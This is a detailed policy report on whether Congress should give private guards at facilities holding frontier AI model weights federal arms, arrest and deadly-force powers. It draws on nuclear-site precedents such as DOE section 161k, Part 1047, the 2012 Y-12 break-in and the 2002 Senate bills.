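# A Federal Statute Giving Arms and Arrest Powers to Guards of Frontier AI Model Weights

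## What private guards may do now and what a federal statute would change

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time, and its weights are the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. In the United States, the buildings that hold them belong mostly to private companies, whose guards generally work under the same state laws as guards at a warehouse or a shopping mall. Congress could change that with a statute letting these guards carry weapons, make arrests and, within limits, use deadly force, which is force that a reasonable person would expect to create a substantial risk of death or serious injury. It has passed laws of this kind for guards at nuclear sites, but not for guards at AI companies. Section 161k of the Atomic Energy Act lets the Energy Department's contractor guards carry arms and make arrests, and it covers their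 use of deadly force. Section 161A gives guards at commercial nuclear plants federal permission to have weapons but no arrest powers.

### Model weights and the companies that hold them

A developer trains a model by running enormous amounts of data through it and adjusting the weights until its output improves. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, puts the size of the resulting file in the terabytes for frontier models and cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimates that running a finished model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The file is worth stealing because training a model costs so much more than running it. A thief can use the model without the data, the research or the expense of training, and needs only computing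 hardware and the model's architecture, which RAND thought an attacker might infer from the weights.

The thief also escapes the developer's control. Many of a deployed model's safeguards are in the weights or close to them, so someone with a copy could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, includes this danger.

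Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic hold the weights of their own models. Cloud companies hold them too, because they rent out the machines on which models train and run. In March 2026 the U.S. military was using Amazon Web Services (AWS) to run the unclassified version of Anthropic's Claude, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers*. Some technology companies occupy whole data centers, while others rent space in a building with other tenants and share responsibility for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). A weight-holding facility is a building, or part of one, where a company stores or runs a usable copy of a frontier model's weights. In a shared building, it may be a single locked hall, and the guard at the front door may work for a contractor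 of the landlord, two or three contracts away from the developer whose model is inside.

Theft and destruction of model weights are separate dangers, and security planners treat them separately. A thief who copies the weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice, and nobody can retrieve the copy. Destruction is obvious at once, but the developer loses mainly service and time if another copy survives elsewhere. RAND's study covers theft but not the protection of a model's integrity and availability. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for withstanding the most capable state attackers, sets different building requirements depending on whether a company is worried only about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage.

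### The ordinary powers of a private guard

Most states require contract guards to hold a license or registration, and a further permit to carry a gun on duty. California, for instance, issues a guard registration and a separate firearms permit. Guard companies sell the services of licensed guards to data centers. SecTek's marketing page *Data Centers*, for example, offers licensed officers, armed and unarmed. In most states, the license regulates the job but gives the guard no added police power.

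A guard who wants to detain someone usually relies on the citizen's power of arrest. Under section 837 of California's Penal Code, a private person may arrest someone for an offense committed in front of them, or when a felony has in fact been committed and they have reasonable cause to believe that person did it. A guard who reasonably but wrongly believes a felony took place can therefore be sued for false arrest, while a police officer who made the same mistake would have legal protection. This is a serious problem in cases of weight theft, because a guard who finds a drive in an engineer's bag can't tell by looking whether it holds a frontier model or whether someone approved the copy.

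Some states give private guards more power than ordinary citizens have to take people into custody for crimes. Virginia, which has the country's largest cluster of data centers, lets a registered armed guard make arrests for offenses committed in the guard's presence at the site the guard's employer is contracted to protect. South Carolina gives licensed guards a sheriff's power of arrest on the property they protect. A federal grant of arrest authority would therefore change a great deal in California but less in South Carolina.

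State laws differ less on deadly force. A guard may shoot if the guard reasonably believes it is necessary to prevent imminent death or serious injury to the guard or someone else. Protecting property alone almost never justifies deadly force. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Iowa Supreme Court upheld damages against the owners of an empty farmhouse who had rigged a shotgun that wounded a trespasser. Texas is the best-known exception. Section 9.42 of its Penal Code permits deadly force in some circumstances to stop a burglary or a nighttime theft, or to stop the thief from escaping with the property. But the section protects land and "tangible, movable property," so it more clearly covers a stolen server than a copied file.

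These rules give a guard more power to stop sabotage than theft. Ordinary self-defense law already lets an armed guard use lethal force against someone setting fire to an occupied building, if nothing less will do, because the fire threatens lives. That justification doesn't cover a thief running for the fence with a drive, who threatens nobody at that moment. A statute could widen the guard's rights against a fleeing thief, but constitutional limits on shooting a fleeing suspect would probably apply once guards exercised public arrest powers.

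Since May 1986, federal law (18 U.S.C. § 922(o)) has also barred private people from possessing machine guns, except those already in lawful private hands when the ban took effect. The ban exempts possession by, or under the authority of, federal and state governments. A private company's guards don't qualify for that exemption merely because they protect something important to the nation. State bans on particular rifles and magazines can also apply to them. Overriding these limits requires firearms preemption, a federal rule that lets named guards hold weapons despite state, local or other federal laws that forbid them.

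Any statute on the subject has to answer seven questions:

- Coverage: which facilities and which guards fall under the law, including guards who work for a landlord or a contractor?
- Trigger: what event brings them under it? It could be a license, a government contract, an application by the company, or a designation, meaning an official decision that a particular facility or class of facilities is covered.
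- Weapons: what may the guards carry, and which state and federal bans give way?
- Arrest: for which crimes, in what places, and on how much evidence?
- Deadly force: may a guard shoot only to save life, or also to stop weights from leaving the site?
- Training: who sets the standard, and who tests the guards against it?
- Oversight: which agency inspects the force, who investigates a shooting, and who pays if a guard injures the wrong person?

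### How companies guard AI sites today

Companies publish little about their guard forces, and much of what is public comes from firms selling the service. Securitas, a large guard company, advertises that some clients need hundreds of officers per data center. This is marketing, but it suggests that the biggest sites already have more than a lone guard. Bloomberg Government reported biometric checkpoints and some robot dogs at data centers. It also reported a jump in inquiries about security services at Salute, a firm that works for 80 percent of data center operators globally. Companies generally do not disclose how many guards carry guns or what orders they have about using them.

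Data center owners decide most security measures for themselves. As of April 2026, Bloomberg Government had found no indication that the Trump administration wanted new security requirements specific to data centers, which are not a separate critical infrastructure sector. According to American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), no federal rule requires operators to run background checks on people with access to AI data centers. Operators also have no general duty to report physical intrusions, so the paper finds that these seldom come to light. Any count of past incidents is therefore probably too low.

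In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes many of the security standards American companies follow, published a draft of Special Publication 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), which was open for comment until September 25. The draft divides an AI data center into zones for computing, data storage, access and management, and examines the threats to each. It covers only the computing environment. NIST leaves the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling controls, the supply chain and the staff to a related initiative.

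The NIST draft is voluntary for private companies, but it could become binding through federal contracts. Agencies have written earlier NIST publications into their contracts, as the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). Wiley Rein also notes that the draft divides responsibility among data center operators, tenants and model owners. That division is sensible for software but awkward for guards, who need a single chain of command. Congress could not take a standard for armed guards from the draft, because it does not cover perimeter security.

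For now, serious trouble at a data center usually means a call to the local police. Goldenberg (2026), in *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, argues that police chiefs and sheriffs need to be included in the planning and need the industry's help to train and prepare.

### The physical attacks of 2026

In the most destructive attack, on March 1, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain when one came down nearby. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in places, water damage from putting out fires (Chan 2026, *Iran's revenge*). The outages disrupted banking and payments (Kahn 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain signal a new kind of war*). American Security Project describes the strikes as the first publicly confirmed military attack on AI-capable data centers.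 Amazon generally builds its services to survive the loss of a single data center, but Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that losing several in one zone could leave too little capacity for the workload.

Attacks inside the United States have been much smaller. On April 6, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center project, and investigators reportedly found a note reading "No Data Centers," according to Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge*. Four days later, the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was attacked. A 20-year-old Texan allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at it, then walked to the company's headquarters. He told security staff there that he meant to burn the building and kill anyone inside, according to the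 federal complaint as summarized by CTC Sentinel (2026), a West Point counterterrorism journal. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged him with trying to murder both Altman and a security guard at the house, OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged with attempted murder* (2026) reported.

On June 21 a man entered a fenced substation in Mesa, Arizona, that supplies a nearby data center, and allegedly set off a homemade bomb while trying to place it on the electrical equipment. He burned himself and called 911, and the damage came to nearly $148,000 (Rossmann, 2026, *Maricopa County Man Indicted For Explosion At Mesa Utility Substation*). Rossmann gives no motive, so the data center may or may not have been the target. In 2021 the FBI arrested a Texas man who planned to blow up a data center in Virginia, after he tried to get the explosive from an undercover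 FBI employee (HSToday, *Texas Militia Forum Member Charged with Plotting to Blow Up Virginia Data Center*).

No one tried to take weights in any of these cases. The American incidents involved fire, bullets and homemade explosives, with no sign of a trained team, and most of the targets were people's homes or equipment away from any data center. The confrontation at OpenAI's headquarters is closest to the situation a statute would address, but ordinary law would already have let an armed guard defend the people inside if the man had started to carry out his threat. The record supports having capable guards, but it is weak evidence that they need new federal powers.

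### Theft over the network and the reply

The main objection to a guard statute is that a company is unlikely to lose its weights to armed intruders. RAND identified 38 methods of attack in nine categories. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's Brain* summarizes the list, starting with running unauthorized code and compromising existing credentials, both of which an attacker can do remotely. RAND also pointed to one leading model, and arguably a second, that had already leaked and could not be recovered. The two were a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model reported in January 2024. Both leaked after the company had shared copies with outsiders, and neither leak involved a break-in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights by any route as of December 2025.

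The second part of the objection concerns insiders. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insider breaches are five times as frequent as breaches by outsiders. The surveys cover data centers in general, so the ratio may not hold for weights, but insider breaches are plausibly more common there too. Guards let insiders in because they have badges.

Better network security gives a determined state more reason to try stealing weights physically, through a bribed employee or a break-in. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would disconnect the systems that hold weights from outside networks and physically limit how fast data can leave them. At one megabit per second, a two-terabyte file would take about six months to transfer, but the same file fits on a portable drive. The draft also requires that transfers too large for the limit travel on encrypted physical media,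 so weights would sometimes leave the building in someone's custody, and a statute that covered only buildings would not cover that person.

The limits of hardware security are a second reason. AI chips increasingly include features that keep data encrypted and shut out other software on the same machine. But Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial chipmakers' threat models exclude physical attacks, so the chipmakers do not promise that these features will stop someone who can handle the machines. The same draft calls physical security the foundation for all its other protections. It also assumes that rival states may want not only to acquire advanced AI but also to keep a competitor from having it, which they could do through sabotage alone.

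All this supports physical security more than it supports armed guards in particular. The main physical measures in the draft's overview are construction standards, double-door entry chambers, protected cabling and shielded racks. But walls and doors only delay intruders, and someone still has to arrive in time to stop them. That could be the local police or a protective force, meaning armed guards organized to stop an attack or theft and not only to report it. The choice depends largely on how fast the police can arrive and what they would face. The police may be enough against a lone arsonist in a city, but a trained team at a remote site could finish an attack or theft before they arrived.

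### Attacks that armed guards cannot stop

Armed guards are useful against people who come to the site to force a way in, carry hardware out, plant a bomb, or hold the building long enough to copy the data inside. Their rifles are of little use against a drone strike and no use against a missile. Brian Levine, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that data centers can do very little to protect themselves from a bomb dropped by an F-16. RAND's list of attack methods includes a military takeover, which no company's guards could be expected to defeat. A law limited to facilities that hold weights would not have helped in the Mesa bombing or the April attacks on houses, because nearby substations usually belong to utilities and executives' homes are far from the servers.

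Other losses bypass guards. An intruder can steal the weights over the network without entering the building. A supplier can ship equipment that someone has already tampered with, and it comes in through the loading dock with the right paperwork. Customers can use a model's answers to train an imitation of it, a technique called distillation that the NIST draft lists among its threats. A guard might catch an insider carrying a drive if the company searches people on the way out, but RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some of the know-how behind a model can pass in a brief conversation or a glance at a screen.

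## Energy Department contractor guards, who have arms, arrest powers and a deadly-force rule

The Energy Department owns the plants and laboratories where the United States builds and maintains its nuclear weapons, but private companies run them and supply the guards. These guards are the closest existing model for a protective force at an AI company. They carry guns and can arrest people for certain federal crimes. In a few situations they may shoot to stop a theft even if the thief is not threatening anyone at that moment. Their powers come from section 161k of the Atomic Energy Act and the department's regulation implementing it, *Limited Arrest Authority and Use of Force by Protective Force Officers* (10 CFR Part 1047).

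### Who may carry a gun

Section 161k, in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, gives its powers to "the Commission," meaning the Atomic Energy Commission, whose weapons work later passed to the Energy Department. The Secretary of Energy can therefore authorize the department's own officers and employees to carry guns, as well as employees of its contractors and of subcontractors "at any tier." Similar wording in an AI statute would cover the landlord's guards at a shared data center.

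The Secretary authorizes particular employees, not the company, and must consider the authorization necessary for the common defense and security. The contractor does not need a separate license or a site designation. Under an AI statute that followed this model, guards would receive these powers after their company had a contract with the department and the Secretary had authorized them.

A contractor's guard must also be protecting "property under the jurisdiction of the United States" that is at a facility the government owns or has under contract, or on its way to or from one. Until 1986 the property had to be "owned by the United States." Congress changed those words in the same amendment that added subcontractors and shipments, so a guard may now carry a gun to protect property the government controls but does not own.

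Section 161k does not list permitted weapons or mention state gun laws. It needs a firearms preemption clause less than a law for private companies would. The federal machine gun ban already exempts possession under the authority of the United States, and a state would have trouble prosecuting a guard for carrying a weapon that a federal agency had authorized.

### Arrests without a warrant

Congress added the power of arrest in 1981. A guard whom the Secretary has authorized to carry a gun may arrest someone without a warrant for any federal offense committed in the guard's presence. The guard may also arrest someone on a reasonable belief that the person has committed or is committing a federal felony, even without having seen the crime. These powers remove much of the risk of a false-arrest suit that a private guard faces in California.

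Guards may make arrests only to enforce the criminal provisions of the Atomic Energy Act or laws about "the property of the United States" in the custody of the Energy Department, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission or a contractor of either. Since 1986, a contractor's guard may also arrest only a person who is in the area of the offense or in direct flight from it. The guard can chase a fleeing thief off the site, for example, but can't arrest the thief at home the next morning. Guards who are federal employees don't have that restriction.

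The 1986 amendment also requires the Secretary to issue guidelines for these powers "with the approval of the Attorney General." The Attorney General, whose Justice Department lawyers prosecute the people the guards arrest, can therefore veto the rules, but doesn't approve individual guards or arrests. Without this requirement, the department that hires the contractors would alone decide how much police power their employees have.

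### The crimes on the list

The regulation, Part 1047, dates from July 1985, before Congress required the Attorney General's approval and limited where contractors' guards can arrest people. The regulation still omits that limit. The limit binds the guards anyway because it is in the statute, but a guard who studied only the regulation would miss it.

Section 161k describes in general terms the laws that guards can enforce, and Part 1047 lists them. Where federal property is involved, the felonies include arson, use of explosives, sabotage, damage to government property, and theft of government property or records. The Atomic Energy Act crimes include trespassing on or photographing the department's installations, and disclosing, receiving or tampering with Restricted Data, the Act's term for information on subjects such as nuclear weapon design. To arrest someone for a felony, a guard must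 have seen the offense or have reasonable grounds to believe the person committed it. For a misdemeanor, the guard must have been present. The Code of Federal Regulations (1985) defined presence to mean that the guard personally observed the crime, so a report from someone else was not enough. The current version omits that definition.

The list omits theft of trade secrets, economic espionage and computer fraud, the federal crimes that would best fit the theft of a company's model weights. If Congress gave AI guards the same powers and list, they could arrest someone for blowing up a government server but would have no clear authority to arrest an engineer for stealing the company's weights.

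A fixed list also goes out of date. Part 1047 still treats theft of or damage to government property as a felony when the amount exceeds $100, although Congress raised the threshold to $1,000 in the 1990s. If a guard arrested someone on reasonable suspicion of doing $500 of damage that the guard didn't see, the arrest would comply with the regulation but exceed the guard's authority under the statute, because the offense is now a misdemeanor and guards can arrest for a misdemeanor only if they see it.

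For any other crime, the guards have to leave the arrest to the FBI, the U.S. Marshals or the local police. Part 1047 makes exceptions for a guard who can make a citizen's arrest under state law, who is also a state peace officer, or whom a federal law enforcement agency has deputized.

The department has changed the list at least once, in a Federal Register (2015) notice that added the crime of assaulting, resisting or impeding a federal officer, but only for guards who are federal employees. Contractors' guards can make arrests for all the other crimes on the list. If an intruder shoves a contractor's guard, the guard therefore needs another ground for an arrest, such as trespass or the state's citizen's arrest law. The department said it needed the change to protect shipments of nuclear weapons and materials, and it put the rule into effect at once, without public comment.

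### The steps of an arrest

Under Part 1047, a guard making an arrest should first state their authority and tell the person they are under arrest, unless doing so would be useless or dangerous. The guard may then search the person and the area within the person's reach for weapons and evidence. After the arrest, the guard gives the Miranda warnings about the right against self-incrimination, and may delay them only until an immediate danger has passed. Federal agents or local police should take custody as soon as practicable. Until then, the guard should not question the person, except for safety reasons, such as finding a bomb, or with permission from the officers investigating the crime.

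The guard may use only as much physical force as is reasonable and necessary to make the arrest, prevent an escape, or defend against force that the guard believes the person is using or about to use. Verbal abuse alone never justifies force.

These are the duties of a police officer in the first minutes of a case, and the guard's role ends there. This arrangement suits a private force because it gives a guard enough power to hold a suspect lawfully without giving a company the power to investigate people. Under it, a guard could search for a hidden drive but could not interview a suspected insider at length.

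### When a guard may shoot

Section 161k doesn't mention deadly force. The rule is in Part 1047, which allows it only in "extreme necessity," when all lesser means have failed or the guard can't reasonably use them. Deadly force must also reasonably appear necessary for at least one of five purposes:

- Self-defense: to protect a guard who reasonably believes that they are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
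- Serious offenses against people: to prevent a crime that puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, such as blowing up an occupied building.
- Nuclear weapons: to prevent the theft, sabotage or unauthorized control of a nuclear weapon or explosive device.
- Special nuclear material, which is chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium: to prevent its theft, sabotage or unauthorized control, if the guard knows or reasonably believes that the site area or shipment holds a Category II quantity or more.
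- Apprehension: to catch or stop a fleeing person who the guard reasonably believes has committed an offense of the kinds just listed, is using a weapon or explosive to escape, or otherwise poses a significant threat of death or serious injury unless caught without delay.

The guard must give a warning before firing if that is feasible, and may not fire warning shots.

The two nuclear grounds go beyond ordinary self-defense law. A guard could shoot a thief who was carrying plutonium toward the fence with no weapon in hand, if nothing less would stop the theft. In a footnote to the apprehension ground, the department justified this by classing these thefts as offenses that "pose a significant threat of death or serious bodily harm." The guard doesn't have to judge what the thief might do with the plutonium, because the department has already made that judgment. The footnote also helps bring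 the rule closer to the Supreme Court's limits on shooting fleeing suspects, which depend on the danger the suspect poses.

Even for nuclear material, the department set a minimum quantity for using deadly force. Category I covers amounts that could produce a nuclear explosion, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2014), a report by Congress's audit agency. Category II amounts can't do so by themselves, but a thief could spread them as radioactive contamination or add them to other stolen material. So the guards may shoot to protect some amounts too small for a bomb, but not trace amounts in a laboratory.

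Part 1047 gives information less protection than weapons or nuclear material. The guards it covers also protect "classified matter", but theft of classified matter is not among the grounds for deadly force. If a spy ran off with a drive of weapon designs, a guard could make an arrest and use reasonable physical force, but could shoot only if the spy also threatened someone's life. A stolen copy of model weights is much more like that drive than like a canister of plutonium. A rule that let guards shoot to stop the theft of weights would therefore go further than the Energy Department's rule for its own classified information.

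A law on model weights could arguably go further and let guards shoot to stop the theft of a few models whose loss might lead to many deaths. A general permission to shoot over classified documents would be far too broad, because they range from trivial to catastrophic. But the guard would still need some way of knowing what the thief was carrying. At a uranium store, the building and the shipping papers make it reasonable to believe that nuclear material is present, whereas a guard who sees a drive in a bag has no such clues about what is on it.

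The department has a stricter deadly-force rule for guards at the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency oil stock. Under Part 1049 of the Code of Federal Regulations (1991), they can make arrests for any federal felony, a broader power than the nuclear guards have, but they may use deadly force only to protect themselves or others at the site from an imminent threat of death or serious injury. They can't shoot to save the oil, or merely to stop someone from escaping. The Reserve is important to national security, but the department evidently did not consider that enough to justify shooting to protect property. The nuclear guards' grounds for using deadly force are based on how many people the stolen material could kill.

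Part 1049 also sets a procedure to follow after a shooting, which Part 1047 lacks. The guard loses the authority to carry a gun and make arrests and moves to other duties until an investigation ends. The site must report the shot to the department's headquarters immediately, and the Reserve's project manager appoints a committee to investigate. An AI statute could combine the narrower arrest list in Part 1047 with these procedures.

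### Why the law does not reach a private data center

Guards at a developer's own data center do not meet several of section 161k's conditions. They do not work for an Energy Department contractor. The weights they protect belong to the company and are not under the jurisdiction of the United States in the way a government stock of uranium is. The government ordinarily neither owns the building nor has it under contract. The Secretary of Energy could not bring these guards under the section by declaring the weights vital to national security, because the Secretary's judgment about necessity applies only to guards who already meet the other conditions.

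A government contract would not necessarily solve the problem. The military uses Claude on Amazon's servers, but section 161k refers to the Energy Department's contractors. If the Energy Department itself rented computing from a private data center and put government equipment there, the Secretary might be able to arm guards to protect that equipment, since the building would be under contract to the United States. But the guards' arrest power would still depend on a law about federal property or a crime under the Atomic Energy Act. A guard might therefore have authority to arrest someone for stealing the government's server but not for stealing the company's weights from the next rack.

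The difference comes from the 1986 amendment, which loosened the condition for carrying guns from ownership to jurisdiction but left the condition for arrests at "the property of the United States." Private AI data centers on Energy Department land might meet only the first condition, because the government would own the ground but not necessarily anything in the building.

The Atomic Energy Act crimes offer one partial way around the property condition. If a model's weights contained Restricted Data, disclosing them could be a crime under the Act no matter who owned the file, and an authorized guard could make an arrest for it. This would cover few commercial models, and it would not itself authorize the guard to carry a gun.

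To extend section 161k to AI companies, Congress would have to do more than add "model weights" to a list of protected things. It would have to replace the section's link to federal property with some other basis for federal power, such as a designation of the facility. It would also have to say which official authorizes the guards and name the crimes for which they can make arrests.

### The cost of the force

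The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semiautonomous agency within the Energy Department, runs the weapons sites. According to GAO, its physical security budget rose from about $360 million in fiscal 2001 to a peak of $728 million in 2008, and was $665 million in 2014. Protective forces generally received around 60 percent, which would be roughly $400 million in 2014. That money covered seven sites, only four of which had Category I material. The figures exclude cybersecurity, security construction and the transport of nuclear materials.

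These numbers are more than a decade old and not adjusted for inflation, so they give only a rough scale. The size of the force is harder to establish. The number of guards at the Oak Ridge sites in Tennessee was classified in 2012, according to Oak Ridge Today, a local news site. An AI company would not need to match the whole program, but the budget suggests that a force able to fight off a trained team costs far more than a few armed officers.

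### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge makes uranium parts for nuclear weapons and stores highly enriched uranium. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal 2012. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three peace activists cut through its fences and reached the building where it keeps the uranium. They were Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, and two Army veterans, Michael Walli, 63, and Greg Boertje-Obed, 57.

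They spray-painted slogans, splashed blood, hung banners and struck a corner of the building with small hammers, according to the Sixth Circuit appeals court in *USA v. Megan Rice* (2015). When a guard arrived, they offered him bread, read him a prepared message and surrendered. They caused about $8,000 in damage, and the government shut the plant for 15 days while it investigated how they had got in. The court counted four layers of fences, but the department's inspector general counted three.

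Alarms had gone off as the activists came through. According to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012), a guard inside the building checked the area with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for that purpose. The camera picked up the activists, but the guard didn't notice them. Another guard silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it came from maintenance workers, who sometimes turned up at night without notice.

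Kirk Garland, who had worked at the department's sites for 30 years, was the first guard to reach the activists. He told the inspector general's staff that he had been on the phone with a supervisor in his vehicle and did not notice the three until they walked up to it. He did not draw his gun. According to the inspector general, he let the activists wander about and take things out of their backpacks, left his weapon exposed, and failed to cover his supervisor, who had arrived and stopped to put on protective gear. The supervisor secured the scene. A lieutenant then locked down the protected area, and tactical teams and armored vehicles searched for other intruders.

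Garland gave Oak Ridge Today a different account. He said he recognized what was going on, called for backup and controlled the activists with verbal commands during the three to five minutes he was alone with them. He saw no need to pull a gun on unarmed people of their age, but said he would have reacted differently if they had had a knife. His employer, WSI Oak Ridge, fired him two weeks after the break-in for failing to take immediate control. Garland said the complaint was that he had turned his back on the three, but Rice told the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, that Garland never took his eyes off them (*Guard Scapegoated in Y-12 Security Debacle*). Garland lost his final appeal for reinstatement in 2014, Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor reported.

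### Why so many guards missed the intruders

The inspector general's findings about the plant were at least as damaging as those about Garland. A fixed camera covering the place where the activists entered had been out of service for about six months. The plant had a backlog of broken equipment and sent guards to look instead. Frequent false alarms may have made those guards complacent. To save money, the guard contractor had ended nightly patrols inside the site and planned to cut 70 jobs.

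Two companies shared responsibility for security. B&W Y-12 ran the plant and maintained its cameras and alarms, while WSI Oak Ridge supplied the guards under a separate contract with the government. The guard company had raised a large number of concerns about new security equipment, many of which the plant operator put off addressing. A federal letter preliminarily blamed both companies, according to Oak Ridge Today. After the break-in, NNSA put the guard contract under the plant operator. Shared AI data centers often split responsibility in a similar way, so they could face the same problem.

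Federal oversight had weakened too. Between 2009 and 2012, the department and NNSA cut back their own inspections and relied more on contractors to assess themselves, and GAO reported that officials later identified some of these changes as causes of the break-in. Federal officials at Y-12 told the inspector general that they could no longer make the contractor fix equipment if a stopgap was in place. Before the break-in, senior NNSA officials had considered Y-12 one of their better sites. During the inspection after the break-in, an inspector found what appeared to be the next day's guard test in a guard company official's patrol vehicle, according to a follow-up review by the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General.

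### Armed guards and protesters

The activists had crossed what the Sixth Circuit called multiple "lethal force" zones, but Part 1047 does not let guards shoot people merely for being inside one. The nuclear-material ground can apply near enriched uranium, but the guard must still reasonably think that shooting is necessary to stop theft, sabotage or unauthorized control, and that lesser means would fail. By the time Garland met the three activists, who had banners and a loaf of bread, no ground for deadly force applied. He was right not to shoot, and the inspector general did not suggest otherwise.

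Critics said Garland should have done more, short of shooting. The backpacks could have held explosives, and protest banners would make a good disguise for an attack. At a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that September, the subcommittee's chairman complained that Garland, the first guard to respond, had apparently not acted with appropriate urgency. Part 1047 gives little guidance on responses short of shooting, because it has rules for physical force and deadly force but none for when to draw or point a gun. Garland said that Y-12 had never trained him to handle demonstrators, although other sites had.

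Better detection might have made the encounter more dangerous. A guard who spotted three figures cutting the inner fence in the dark would not have known their ages or seen their banners, and could more plausibly have believed they were coming for the uranium. Protesters at an AI site would face the same danger if Congress let guards shoot to protect model weights. Barriers, lights and loudspeakers would give guards more time to find out who they were dealing with, and guards would have to use that time under the necessity requirement.

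Part 1047 lists both trespass and damage to government property, and the activists committed both, so the guards could detain them without relying on the sabotage law. The guards held the three until the inspector general's agents arrived, formally arrested them and took them to jail. Prosecutors at first charged them with trespass and property damage, but after the activists refused to plead guilty, they replaced the trespass charge with sabotage, which carries up to 20 years. A jury convicted all three, and the trial judge sentenced the men to 62 months and Rice to 35.

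The Sixth Circuit reversed the sabotage convictions in 2015 by two votes to one. It held that the crime requires an intent to interfere with the nation's capacity to wage war or defend itself, and that painting slogans and delaying a shipment did not show that intent. The ruling concerned the criminal statute, not the rules for guards, but Part 1047 also uses the word "sabotage" in both of its nuclear grounds for deadly force and doesn't define it. Federal prosecutors and judges disagreed about whether the activists were saboteurs even after a full trial, so an armed guard needs a much clearer definition. A law for AI facilities could limit the word to acts likely to kill people, which would exclude a protester who smashes a camera or cuts a cable.

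## Commercial nuclear plant guards, who have federal weapons permission but no arrest powers

Private companies own nearly all the commercial nuclear power plants in the United States and either employ the guards themselves or hire a contractor. These plants are therefore a closer match for an AI developer's data center than the Energy Department's weapons sites are. Section 161A of the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress added in 2005, allows the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses the plants, to let their guards have weapons that state and federal laws would otherwise forbid, including machine guns. It doesn't let the guards make arrests, and it has no rule on deadly force. In 2002, a Senate committee had approved a bill that included arrest powers as well as weapons.

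### The bills that offered arrest powers

The Commission wanted more authority for plant guards even before the attacks of September 11, 2001. In the 1999–2000 Congress, the Senate passed a provision on the subject in S. 1627, but it did not become law. Senators James Inhofe and Bob Smith later sponsored a nearly identical proposal, S. 1586. Their committee, the Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works, folded it into a larger bill, S. 1746, and explained it in the report *Nuclear Security Act of 2002* (2002).

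S. 1746, which Harry Reid, Hillary Clinton and three other senators introduced in November 2001, would originally have made the guards federal employees. The committee dropped that idea before approving the bill in July 2002. Under the amended version, the plant's owner would still hire the guards, and the Commission would station one of its employees at each site to coordinate security. A federal antiterrorism team, drawn from existing agencies, would help protect the perimeter.

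Even this smaller federal presence was expensive. The Congressional Budget Office assumed 16 antiterrorism teams of 10 people each and estimated that they would cost $232 million over five years. It estimated that coordinators at 84 sites would cost another $54 million. It expected all the bill's new security regulations, including those on guards' weapons, to cost the government $8 million. Giving private guards more authority costs the government far less than sending its own people, although the companies still have to pay for the guards.

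Section 6 of the amended bill would have given plant guards roughly the same powers as the Energy Department's contractor guards. The Senate Committee on Environment and Public Works called the two sets of powers "equivalent" and said the Commission had requested the provision. The bill would have rewritten section 161k, which covered, and still covers, only guards protecting property under federal jurisdiction. The new wording added guards at any licensed facility the Commission designated and guards protecting privately held property "of significance to the common defense and security," including property in transit. Congress would need to make a very similar change to extend section 161k to AI companies, so the 2002 bill is a useful starting point for a drafter.

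A proposed new section, 170D, would have given plant guards the same power to arrest without a warrant that contractor guards have under section 161k, with the same limit on where they could use it. Even guards with permission to carry weapons could have made arrests only after a separate application to the Commission, so a plant could have had armed guards without arrest powers.

The bill described the crimes by category. Guards could enforce the Atomic Energy Act's criminal provisions, laws "applicable to" a designated facility, and laws applicable to important property in a licensee's custody. These categories don't go out of date as the Energy Department's fixed list has. In an AI statute, they could cover theft of trade secrets without naming it. But a guard might not know whether a particular offense qualified. The bill left such details to guidelines that the Attorney General would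 have to approve.

Arrest powers limited to federal crimes are of little use at a private site unless Congress also makes the likely offenses federal crimes. Burglary and assault at a power plant are ordinarily state crimes. The committee therefore proposed widening two federal offenses. The ban on bringing weapons or explosives into a nuclear facility without permission would extend to licensed private plants, and the sabotage offense would extend to fuel factories and some damage to plants under construction.

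The committee also said that section 6 would let the Commission protect guards from state prosecution for firing their guns on duty. The bill's wording does not clearly do this. It authorizes guards to "carry and use" weapons and calls for guidelines, but it never mentions prosecution or immunity, and a guard on trial for a shooting would want that protection in the statute.

### Why Congress passed only the weapons half

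The committee published its report on November 12, 2002, shortly before that Congress ended, and the Senate never voted on the bill. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 revived the weapons provision as section 161A, but without the arrest powers. It also widened the federal crimes of sabotage and of bringing weapons into nuclear facilities. A plant guard who catches someone committing one of these crimes still has no federal power to arrest them.

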